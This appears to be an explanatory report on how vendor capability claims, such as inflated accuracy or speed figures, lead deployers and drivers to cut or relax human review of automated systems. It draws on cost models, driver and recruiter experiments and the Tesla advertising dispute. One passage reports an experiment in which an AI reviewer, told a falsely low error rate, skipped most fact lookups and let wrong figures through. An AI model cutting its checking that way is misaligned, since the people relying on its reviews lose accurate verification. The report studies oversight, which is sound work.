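# How vendor capability claims change the amount of human oversight deployers keep

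## Capability claims, human oversight and the staffing decision

Organisations that automate a task often keep people to check the results. A bank that reads invoices with software has clerks who check what the software has read, and a hospital that sorts scans with an algorithm has radiologists who can overrule it. These people cost money, so the organisation has to decide how many to keep, which should depend on how often the system goes wrong. Buyers often decide before they know this, when the only failure rate available may be the seller's. If the seller has exaggerated the system's reliability, the buyer may keep too few people. But buyers also cut staff for reasons of their own, and some would have cut just as deeply whatever the seller had told them, so it is hard to tell which cuts were caused by the seller's claims.

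The vendor is the company that makes or sells an automated system. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system and decides how to supervise it, such as a ministry, a call centre or a driver who switches on a car's steering assistance. A capability claim is any statement, product name, score or savings figure from which a buyer learns what a system can do. Stated accuracy is the accuracy a user or buyer is told the system has. Measured reliability is how often the system is right on the deployer's own cases, which can be established only by checking them.

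A capability claim can mislead without being false. In 2025 OpenAI announced GDPval, a set of test tasks drawn from professional work, and said AI models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares that claim with the GDPval research paper, which found that GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert reviewed the output and redid what failed. An expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft of it, so even an instantaneous model could not make that workflow more than about 3.7 times faster. The hundredfold figure counts only the model's running time and excludes human oversight, so a manager who plans staffing around it leaves out the reviewers from the start.

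A buyer who sees only a system's overall score cannot tell how well it does on the quality that matters most. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) points out that the usual error rates for text-reading software treat a misread letter in a paragraph much like a slip that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. Lonkar also proves that, under any weighted average of several qualities, one system can outscore another while doing worse on the quality that matters most.

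### What a claim can reduce

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when they see reason to, and they succeed to the extent that harms become less likely and less severe. A person who sits beside the machine and never catches anything does not meet this definition. In everyday terms, oversight is people checking, correcting or stopping an automated system, together with the staff, time and attention this takes.

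Gaube and colleagues divide oversight arrangements into personnel, technology and organisation, which includes the time people have for the job. An inflated capability claim can weaken each of these.

Staff numbers are the easiest to see because they show up on the payroll. The people at risk include reviewers, who check outputs, and fallback staff, who can do the work when the system fails. Fallback staff are easy to undervalue because they may have nothing to do in a good month. People also lose skill at a task when they stop doing it.

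Reviewers can become less attentive even if their number stays the same, and twenty who glance at each case provide less oversight than five who read it. Researchers call the resulting error overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when checking would have shown it to be wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind. A clerk may distrust a system and still accept its output without checking to save time. They add that an organisation can encourage overreliance by treating a system as authoritative, which signals to staff that checking is unnecessary. A vendor's claim can therefore affect how carefully reviewers check, even if it persuades only the head of their department.

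Lijo derives the same effect from a model of checking as a search for mistakes. A worker who underestimates the error rate stops looking sooner, and so finishes faster but misses more mistakes. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people, using short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When they put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. Because the instructions also stated how much a lookup and a missed error would count against it, the result demonstrates the arithmetic of the search model more than it shows how human checkers behave.

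A drop in attention does not prove that anyone exaggerated the system's capabilities. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs the personal effort of verifying against the employer's standards for judging results. Such a worker can rationally delegate too much and verify too little, without any psychological bias, even while the system is improving.

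Monitoring tools and logs are the least visible form of oversight. They include alerts, screens that show the source document beside the system's reading of it, and records of what reviewers changed. Lonkar wants evaluators to distinguish four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, makes a correct output wrong, or escalates an unclear case. Evaluators cannot do this without a log, but a deployer who expects almost no failures has little reason to pay for one. Without a log, an organisation can keep all its reviewers and still not know whether they catch errors.

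### The break-even failure rate

Whether checking is worth its cost comes down to four quantities. Write *p* for the share of cases in which the system fails, *d* for the share of those failures that a reviewer catches, *L* for the loss from a failure that gets through, and *c* for the cost of one check. Reviewing every case pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the loss that an average check prevents. The two sides are equal when *p* is *c* / (*d* × *L*), which is the break-even failure rate. Human review saves more than it costs when *p* is above this rate.

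A hypothetical deployer handles 100,000 cases a month. A check costs $4, reviewers catch 80% of failures, and each failure that gets through costs $200. The break-even failure rate is 4 / (0.8 × 200), or 2.5%. Reviewing every case costs $400,000 a month, and the losses this prevents depend only on the failure rate.

| Failure rate | Failures a month | Failures reviewers catch | Loss they prevent | Result of dropping review |
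|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the vendor's claim) | 1,000 | 800 | $160,000 | saves $240,000 |
| 2.5% (break-even) | 2,500 | 2,000 | $400,000 | no difference |
| 5% (the real rate) | 5,000 | 4,000 | $800,000 | loses $400,000 |

A deployer who believes the claim expects to gain $240,000 a month by laying off the reviewers. If the real rate is 5%, the deployer loses $400,000 a month instead.

An inflated claim changes the right staffing decision only when the break-even rate, here 2.5%, lies between the claimed rate and the true one. Suppose the vendor claims 0.1% and the truth is 2%. The claim is off by a factor of twenty, but dropping review still saves $80,000 a month because both rates are below 2.5%. If the vendor instead claims 2% and the truth is 3%, the exaggeration is much smaller, but dropping review loses $80,000 a month instead of saving the expected $80,000.

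The reasoning is older than AI. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who worked on industrial quality, gave factories a rule for deciding whether to inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it using Deming's own figures. The rule compares the share of bad parts with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share is below that ratio, the factory inspects no parts, and if it is above, the factory inspects them all. Deming's rule assumes that inspection is perfect. Lonkar derives a version for fallible reviewers, in which review lowers the expected loss only when the chance that an output is correct is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance that an error remains after review. This agrees with the example above. At a 2.5% failure rate, reviewers who miss a fifth of failures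 leave errors in 0.5% of cases, and *c*/*L* is 2%, so the threshold is 97.5% correct, which is the same as a 2.5% failure rate.

All four inputs are hard to know, and managers may examine the catch rate least. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the main US food-assistance programme, also assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors put before them, and repeats the exercise at 60% and 100%. In the example, the break-even rate is 3.3% with a 60% catch rate and 2% with a 100% catch rate. People are also poor judges of their own catch rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 participants supervised an AI coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

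The loss per failure is harder to set because it depends on whose losses are counted. Lijo observes that the loss from a missed error often falls on someone other than the person who skipped the check. If the deployer bears only $50 of each $200 loss and its customers bear the rest, its private break-even failure rate rises to 10%. It then gains by dropping review at a real failure rate of 5%, so it would keep too few people even with perfectly accurate information from its vendor.

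### What goes when the reviewers go

While review continues, reviewers will notice a false claim within days if they expected to catch 800 failures a month and are catching 4,000. After review stops, the 5,000 failures still happen, but they show up as complaints, refunds and corrections in other departments, some of them months later, and nobody has the job of counting them. The saving of $400,000 in reviewers' pay, however, appears in the accounts in the first month.

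Lijo describes two ways of measuring an analyst's work as a stopwatch and a ledger. By the stopwatch, an analyst who approves a flawed draft in six minutes does better than one who spends thirty-four minutes finding its two wrong figures. On the ledger, the twenty-eight minutes saved count as work left for whoever finds the mistakes later. A deployer who drops review because of a capability claim switches to the stopwatch, and people inside the organisation may then be unable to tell for some time whether the claim is true.

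Deming's rule included a safeguard against this. According to SPC for Excel, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis, who applied the rule to examples from manufacturing, calls continuous monitoring of the process a critical assumption behind it. For an automated system, the equivalent is to keep auditing a sample of cases, which must be larger if the deployer needs to detect rarer failures. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) counts audits of automatically handled transactions as part of the human workload when it calculates the break-even cost of review. By that accounting, automation always saves somewhat less than the full cost of the reviewers. A business case that claims the full $400,000 omits the cost of the audits that could show it to be wrong.

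### When less oversight is right

The formula can also show that a deployer is reviewing too much. If the system in the example really does fail in 1% of cases, a deployer who reviews everything is wasting $240,000 a month. Deming found a manufacturer doing this with circuits for television sets. Testing one circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all, at a loss of nearly $18 per set. Deming also described a department store where a check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to fix downstream. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so checking everything was cheapest.

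A vendor's update can also improve a system's reliability enough to cross the break-even rate, so a review team that was worth its cost last year may find almost nothing this year. Lijo had an AI reviewer check 20 briefs that another model had written without errors. The reviewer corrected nothing, and the pair cost 2.2 times as much as a single stronger model that wrote the briefs alone. Human reviewers also sometimes change correct outputs into wrong ones. But improvement may not come when expected. In several of the cases Papadakis examined, the factory never controlled its process well enough to stop inspecting everything.

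Deployers can check only some cases if they can tell which ones are risky. Lonkar treats this as a routing problem, in which the system passes its low-confidence cases to people, within limits set by the number of reviewers and the organisation's tolerance for errors. How well a system identifies its own risky cases then matters as much as its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Over 100,000 cases, that is a difference of 9,600 checks, which a buyer could not have predicted from stated accuracy.

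### What a case has to show

A cut in oversight therefore doesn't prove that the deployer made a mistake, or that a vendor caused any mistake it did make. Concluding that an inflated claim led a deployer to keep too few people requires evidence for four causal links.

To show that a vendor's claim overstated what the system could do, investigators need a measurement of how it performed on the deployer's cases, at about the time of the claim, using the claim's definition of "failure". If the deployer had stopped checking, that measurement may not exist, and investigators have to reconstruct it from complaints and reversed decisions.

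A vendor's capability claim affects a staffing decision only if the decision-makers relied on it. Good evidence of this is a business case that repeats the vendor's figure, minutes of the meeting that approved the cut in oversight staff, or testimony from the people who were there.

Evidence that the vendor's claim caused the fall in oversight is what is most often missing, because it depends on a hypothetical staffing level, the one the deployer would have chosen had the claim been accurate. The order of decisions can help establish the cause. If managers fixed the number of job cuts before they chose a vendor, the claim cannot have produced that number, though it may have reduced objections to it.

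Harm or a reversal followed. Harm means losses that the missing reviewers would probably have prevented. A reversal means that the deployer rehired staff or restored checks. A reversal is weaker evidence than harm because organisations also rehire when demand rises or a new manager arrives.

### Rival causes

Three other explanations compete with the vendor's claim, and the labour-market evidence of 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of how strong they are.

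Savings targets may determine how many staff a company keeps. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were piloting or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the rate was nearly the same among companies with good returns as among those with modest or negative ones. If companies had based cuts on what their systems had proved able to do, the successful ones should have cut more. Savings targets set by management fit this pattern well, but so do inflated vendor claims, since a buyer who believes them also cuts without waiting for results. The survey is therefore evidence against measured performance as the driver, but it does little to show whether targets or vendor claims were responsible. Some targets are unrelated to what a system can do. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't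 paying off in the way companies think*, reports that Microsoft and Meta said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash while they spent heavily on AI infrastructure.

Deployers also make their own forecasts, which can be too optimistic even without a vendor's influence. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 financial executives in the United States near the end of 2025. The productivity gains these executives perceived from AI were larger than the gains implied by their companies' revenue and employment. This does not show that the executives were wrong, because Baslandze and colleagues think the gap likely reflects a delay before revenue catches up and quality improvements that revenue does not yet capture. The paper also cites earlier work in which information about AI's potential changed firms' beliefs and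 increased adoption, so a company's internal forecast may originate in a vendor's sales presentation.

Finally, employers attribute some layoffs to AI afterwards when the cuts had other causes. The most quoted figures come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced job cuts. Companies cited AI for 112,713 US cuts from January to July 2026, more than double the 54,836 for all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which cautions that the count records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure cause. The firm's latest report, by Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts in November 2026 at 75,321. Companies attributed 28% of them to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), and a third to market and economic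 conditions. Employers have a motive to prefer the AI explanation. An expert quoted in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear* called such announcements "the kind of thing investors want to hear".

The popular name for this practice, "AI-washing", obscures the most important distinction here. According to Fortune (2026), the market research firm Forrester applies the term both to companies that use AI as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted and to companies that lay people off before the gains they expect from AI have arrived. Vendor claims played no part in the first group's decisions, or served only as cover, while the second group may well have believed them. The Challenger count combines both groups and does not record whether the people who lost their jobs were the ones checking the AI systems.

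## Experiments on what people do when told a system is capable or accurate

When an organisation cuts its reviewers after buying a system, nobody can observe how many it would have kept if the vendor had described the system differently. Experimenters can test the effect of a description by randomly assigning people to two groups, giving both groups the same system with different descriptions, and comparing how closely each group supervises it. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with drivers, recruiters and online workers. The participants did not decide how many people to employ, but the results show whether a claim can reduce the attention people give a machine.

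### One car under two names

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, sponsored the experiment that most closely tests marketing language. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) put 90 drivers in the same 2018 Cadillac for about 31 miles of Maryland highway. The car's system steers, accelerates and brakes by itself on mapped, divided highways. It cannot change lanes or swerve, and it may hand control back without notice, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. The researchers hid the car's logos and told half the drivers that the system was called DriveAssist and the other half that it was AutonoDrive.

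Some drivers read a booklet about the system, some watched a video, and some rode along while a researcher demonstrated it. The versions that called the system DriveAssist stressed its limitations and the driver's responsibility, while those that called it AutonoDrive stressed its capabilities and how much work it saved. The DriveAssist booklet said that the system "does not work reliably in all conditions", and the AutonoDrive booklet said that it "works reliably under most limited-access highway conditions", though both statements can be true of the same car. In the AutonoDrive video, the driver put her hands behind her head and smiled, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice.

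Singer and Jenness state that neither version contained false information or left out important safety information, although the AutonoDrive booklet called the system "self-driving", a term their report reserves for higher levels of automation. Even so, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly answered after the training that they had to pay attention to the road and be ready to take over at all times.

Their other answers and their driving differed a good deal. In the table, *p* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the training made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

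| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected the car to avoid a vehicle moving into its lane from alongside | 4% | 42% | below 0.001 |
| Expected it to avoid a slower motorcycle ahead | 53% | 82% | 0.001 |
| Expected it to avoid a construction worker standing in the lane | 16% | 27% | 0.024 |
| More willing to make a hands-free phone call than in an ordinary car | 36% | 62% | 0.004 |
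| More willing to make a handheld phone call | 13% | 45% | 0.014 |
| More willing to eat | 27% | 65% | 0.001 |
| Share of time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% | 0.014 |
| Share of time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% | 0.22, tested at 4 seconds |

The first row is the most worrying. The system responds only to vehicles in front, and all the training materials included this limit, yet 42% of the AutonoDrive group expected it to avoid a car cutting in from the side. These drivers knew they had to pay attention, but many were wrong about which dangers they had to handle themselves, which gave them less reason to watch the next lane.

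The hands and feet results are less serious than they look because the system permits hands-free driving. They measure confidence and how far a driver has to reach in an emergency. The phone and eating results come from a questionnaire, not observed behavior. Both booklets told drivers to pay attention, but only the DriveAssist one also told them not to use a handheld device, which may explain part of the gap in the phone results.

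Slow responses would be the best evidence of danger, but the statistical evidence for them is the weakest. Near the end of the outward leg, the car left its mapped area and returned control without notice. Singer and Jenness had chosen four seconds as the limit for a safe response before the analysis, and at that limit the two groups did not differ significantly. They could use at most 76 drivers for this test. The researcher in the passenger seat also told slow drivers to take the wheel, which shortened the longest delays. The fact sheet that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) issued under the same title gives the five-second result but omits the nonsignificant result at four seconds. Körber and colleagues (2018) found a clearer effect in a German simulator experiment with a more automated car, which Singer and Jenness cite. Drivers who received an introduction that promoted trust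 in the car looked away from the road for longer, took over more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash.

The form of the training did significantly affect late responses. Drivers who had seen the live demonstration were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds. They also kept their feet off the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had watched the video. Vendors also use live demonstrations to sell automation to organisations, and a successful demonstration does not show buyers how often the system fails.

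The experiment changed the name, text, pictures and tone together, so it cannot isolate the effect of a name such as Tesla's Autopilot. It suggests that noticing an exaggeration gives people limited protection against overestimating the system. After the drive, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said that the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group as a whole still overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist group did.

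### Why a better machine can get less checking

People who check less may be acting sensibly on what they believe. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, builds a model of this and then tests it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter decides whether to hire a candidate who is either good or bad, and a share *h* of all candidates are good. A machine gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, on which good candidates tend to come out high and bad ones low. A number *a* measures the machine's precision. At *a* = 1 the score contains no information, and as *a* grows the scores of good and bad candidates separate completely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate with score *s* is good is

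*P* = *h* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*h* *s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. Examining the candidate always reveals the truth but takes effort, which reduces this payoff by *C*, so examining is worth 1 − *C*. Acting on the score alone is worth the chance of being right, which is the larger of *P* and 1 − *P*. The recruiter therefore examines a candidate only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, where there is enough doubt to justify the effort. A more precise machine moves *P* towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter examines fewer candidates.

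Dell'Acqua's first theorem is that a more precise machine can lead to worse joint decisions. A recruiter with a useless machine examines everyone and one with a perfect machine examines nobody, and neither makes mistakes. Between these extremes, the recruiter accepts some scores unexamined, and some of those are wrong. The second theorem is that a recruiter who underestimates the machine makes better joint decisions, because the extra doubt leads to extra examinations, which in the model never fail.

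A worked example shows the size of these effects. Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.1. A machine whose score points the right way for 75% of candidates has *a* = 2, and one that does so for 85% has *a* ≈ 2.74. The formula then gives these results:

| Machine's true accuracy | Accuracy the recruiter believes | Candidates examined | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
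| 85% | 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 85% | 75% | 75% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 85% | 56% | 4.8% |

When recruiters know how accurate the machine is, replacing one that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time cuts examinations by more than a third and raises the error rate from 1.0% to 1.6%. With a machine that is right 97% of the time, the error rate falls to 0.6%. The third row illustrates the second theorem.

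The last row represents an inflated vendor claim. Dell'Acqua does not discuss this case, but it follows from the same formula. A recruiter who believes a 75% accurate machine is 85% accurate makes almost five times as many mistakes as one who knows its true accuracy.

The second theorem assumes that examination is perfect. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out an overconfident recruiter who overrules a machine that is the better judge. The theorem also ignores the effort that examination takes. In the example, the recruiter who underestimates the 85% machine makes fewer mistakes than one who knows its accuracy, but ends up slightly worse off once the effort of the extra examinations is deducted (0.923 per candidate against 0.935).

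### Recruiters who knew their tool's accuracy

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing platform and asked each to assess 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked with no AI, with a tool that was right about 75% or 85% of the time, or with one that was always right. The instructions gave the tool's accuracy as "about 75%", "about 85%" or "more than 99%". The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The analysis covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

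The table's figure for each tool is the average for recruiters who had no tool plus the difference Dell'Acqua estimated for that tool. The ten-point score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a confident correct answer scores highest and a confident wrong one lowest.

| Tool's stated accuracy | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Ten-point score |
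|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | n/a | 20 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not open significantly more of each application, and all groups made about eight clicks per candidate. They may have spent the extra time weighing advice they had reason to doubt.

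The experiment gives clear evidence that recruiters with the better tool paid less attention, but much weaker evidence that they made worse decisions. The difference between the two groups on the ten-point scale is borderline significant, with a *p* of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis controls for. The groups' shares of correct decisions differ by one percentage point, with a *p* of about 0.5, so chance could easily explain the difference.

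The recruiters were inattentive, but they also overruled correct advice. Those whose tool was 85% accurate were right 74% of the time, though they would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. They must have overruled correct advice more often than wrong advice. Even the recruiters whose tool was always right got about 15% of decisions wrong by ignoring it.

Recruiters who described themselves as experienced gained more than the others from the 75% tool (3.1 percentage points versus 0.4) but less from the perfect tool (10.9 versus 16.8). Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the tool is flawed but hurts when it is perfect. If so, an organisation that trusts an inflated claim and lets its most experienced reviewers go loses the people most able to compensate for the system's faults. However, the subgroups are small,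 and the estimated gains from the 75% tool are imprecise.

Every accuracy statement in this experiment was true, so the tools' claimed and actual accuracy varied together. Recruiters with the 75% tool expected more mistakes, but they also saw more, and resolving disagreements between the tool's advice and their own judgement takes time. The results cannot show what recruiters would do with a 75% accurate tool described to them as 85% accurate.

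### Changing only the stated figure

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied a model's stated accuracy while showing every subject the same predictions, 80% of which were correct. The 1,994 subjects, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, predicted whether participants in 40 real speed dates had wanted to meet their partner again. For each date, subjects made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, and others were told that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of an earlier set of daters.

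The researchers did this without lying by building four models that had those accuracies on earlier data but made the same predictions about the 40 dates. A vendor can do the same, by accident or on purpose, when it quotes a true test score from data unlike the buyer's.

In the first half of the task, before anyone had feedback, people changed their answers to match the model's more often when they had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95%. Those who had read 60% or 70% behaved much like those who had read no figure, so the low figures didn't make people more cautious. The effect was modest, with stated accuracy explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. A bonus of ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

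*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports an experiment in which 281 subjects decided ten loan applications with advice from a system. Subjects who were told that the system was 75% accurate relied on it as much as subjects who had only its advice. This fits the earlier experiment, in which stating an accuracy of 70% had no more influence than stating none. Together, the two studies suggest that a stated figure changes behaviour mainly when it is high, as the figures vendors advertise usually are.

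People in the loan experiment also relied on the system too little. The system was right in seven of the ten cases, while its users were right 52% of the time. He and colleagues suspected that people did not grasp what 75% meant, so for some subjects they compared it to the reliability of a weather forecast, a vaccine or French trains. These subjects did worse, at 48%, and a second study with 248 people also found that analogies did not help people rely on the system appropriately. He and colleagues think it more likely that people overestimated their own ability to judge loans, since 20 people in a pilot got only 43% of the cases right without advice.

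A false figure had a much stronger effect on Lijo's AI reviewer than on the human subjects, but that reviewer was software following written costs and probabilities. The human subjects had their own opinions about dates and loans and often preferred those opinions.

### How far experience corrects a false figure

Halfway through the speed-dating task, Yin and colleagues showed each subject their own score and the model's on the first 20 predictions. The model's stated accuracy still influenced people afterwards, but much less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6%.

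A further experiment, with 757 people, tested a model that was right in only 55% of the first 20 cases. Subjects had read that its accuracy was either 60% or 90%. Those told 90% followed the model more until they saw its score on those 20 cases, after which the two groups behaved alike. But in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and the higher figure still raised reliance after people had seen the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap between the stated figures made a remaining effect large enough to detect.

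Seeing that a model's accuracy had been exaggerated did not necessarily make people more careful. In the first experiment, subjects who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% agreed with it more in the second half than in the first. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 3.4% of subjects. But when the model fell much further short of the claim, scoring 55% instead of 90%, people did not clearly increase their reliance on it, even if they had scored below 55% themselves.

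These corrections depended on researchers who knew the right answers, counted the errors and showed people the result on a screen. Most deployers have no such screen and would have to pay someone to do this work. Twenty cases are also too few to reliably detect rare failures. A system that fails in 5% of cases has about a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, so a short trial can appear to confirm a vendor's claim of a 1% failure rate.

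The Maryland drivers had experience with the system but no score, and the experience made them more confident. They drove for about half an hour, in dry daylight, on an easy road where situations the system could not handle were rare. Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group, which had heard the sales talk, was significantly more confident than the more cautious DriveAssist group in all eight collision scenarios on the questionnaire. Afterwards the difference was significant in only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident and moved most of the way to the AutonoDrive group's beliefs. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight bend rose from 27% to 62%, while the share among AutonoDrive drivers rose from 56% to 67%.

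Singer and Jenness contrast this with a simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems (2013), in which 51 people used adaptive cruise control on three drives over six weeks. Some had read an accurate description of the system, and others had read one that overstated or understated what it could do. Their beliefs converged on the truth, and the people who had read the overstated description ended up trusting the system least. Singer and Jenness think the results differed because their own drivers rarely met events that could confirm or contradict their beliefs. In a later road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), 15 drivers made the same trip ten times and tended to forget the limitations they had learned about in training but never met on the road.

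People can also look for failures and miss them, as the 36 supervisors of an AI coding agent did with their generic checks. When failures are frequent, visible and counted, people quickly learn that a claim is false. But human reviewers are often there to catch failures that are rare and hard to see, and a buyer may believe the vendor's figure for those failures for a long time.

### From one person's attention to an organisation's staffing

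Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, these experiments provide causal evidence that accounts of real layoffs usually lack. They show that a favourable description can make people supervise the same system less closely, even if every statement in it is defensible, but not that it makes an organisation employ fewer supervisors.

The break-even calculation connects the two. It treats the share of failures that reviewers catch as fixed, but a claim that makes reviewers less attentive may lower it. The hypothetical deployer with a break-even failure rate of 2.5% had reviewers who caught 80% of failures. If they hear that the system almost never fails and start catching only 40%, the break-even rate doubles to 5%, unless their checks also become cheaper. If the system actually fails 4% of the time, review was worth its cost before the claim but isn't afterwards. A manager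 who then studies the reviewers' results will find that they catch too few failures to justify their pay, and may cut them on good evidence without realizing that the claim had made them less effective.

The experiments also support an argument for less human involvement. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did worse with the 85% tool than the tool would have done alone, and the subjects in He and colleagues' loan experiment also did worse than their tool would have done alone. An employer that found similar results in its own cases would have a reason to reduce oversight, regardless of what a vendor promised. It would first have to find out whether other reviewers, or the same reviewers with more time, did better. The recruiters spent 20 to 30 seconds on each application, and the loan subjects were online workers who had two practice cases.

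Staffing decisions differ from these tasks in ways that could make a claim matter more or less. In the experiments, the person who heard the claim also checked the machine. In a company, an executive may hear it from a salesperson while the reviewers hear nothing, so the company can cut reviewers without changing how carefully the rest work. The executive may also be able to consult advisers, run a pilot project or ask other customers, which the subjects could not do. But the executive may have a savings target that makes the claim welcome, whereas the subjects could not save a salary by checking less. A subject who trusted the model too much could correct that on the next speed date, while a company that has dismissed its reviewers has to recruit and train new ones.

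The results apply most directly to private motorists. A driver who buys a car with steering assistance hears the manufacturer's claims, decides how much to supervise the system and does all the supervising, so if the driver's attention lapses, no one else is overseeing the system.

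## Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla has used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving, or FSD, since 2016. Autopilot matches the speed of traffic and helps steer within a marked lane, while FSD also responds to stop signs and traffic lights, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*. Newer versions of FSD can steer through city streets to a destination. Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2 (partial driving automation) systems, like the Cadillac system in the Maryland experiment, so the driver has to supervise them the whole time.

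Drivers reduce oversight by looking away from the road rather than by dismissing reviewers. They benefit immediately, because using a phone is more interesting than watching a car steer itself. Harm is rare, and much of it may fall on a pedestrian or on people in another car. This raises the driver's private break-even failure rate, the rate at which the expected harm to the driver equals the benefit of looking away.

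Daily use does not quickly reveal how often the car fails. Suppose a car would crash once every 10,000 miles, on average, if nobody intervened. Someone who drives it 1,000 miles a month has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure in the first month, and a 74% chance of seeing none in three months. The car will seem to drive itself, but left unsupervised it would crash about 70 times as often as the average American car, which crashes roughly once every 700,000 miles by Tesla's benchmark.

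### What Tesla advertised

From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with Autopilot and Full Self-Driving could not drive themselves then and still cannot, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the marketing also suggested only "legal reasons" prevented full autonomy.

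Tesla also told customers repeatedly, in its marketing and manuals, that the systems were not autonomous and needed constant supervision, and it argues that nobody can buy or use them without seeing these warnings, according to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. An attentive buyer therefore knew that supervision was required. But drivers can learn from a warning that they are responsible without learning what they will have to catch, as happened in Maryland.

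### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses car makers and dealers, and can suspend their licences for misleading advertising. It began investigating Tesla in 2021, filed accusations in 2022 and amended them in November 2023. In June 2024 an administrative law judge refused to dismiss the case. The ruling did not address the merits of the case (Claims Journal, *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV*, 2024).

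The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. According to WardsAuto, the DMV presented examples from Tesla's website, emails and social media, along with user complaints. Tesla objected that the Constitution entitled it to a jury and protected its marketing as free speech (Daily Journal, *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising*, 2025).

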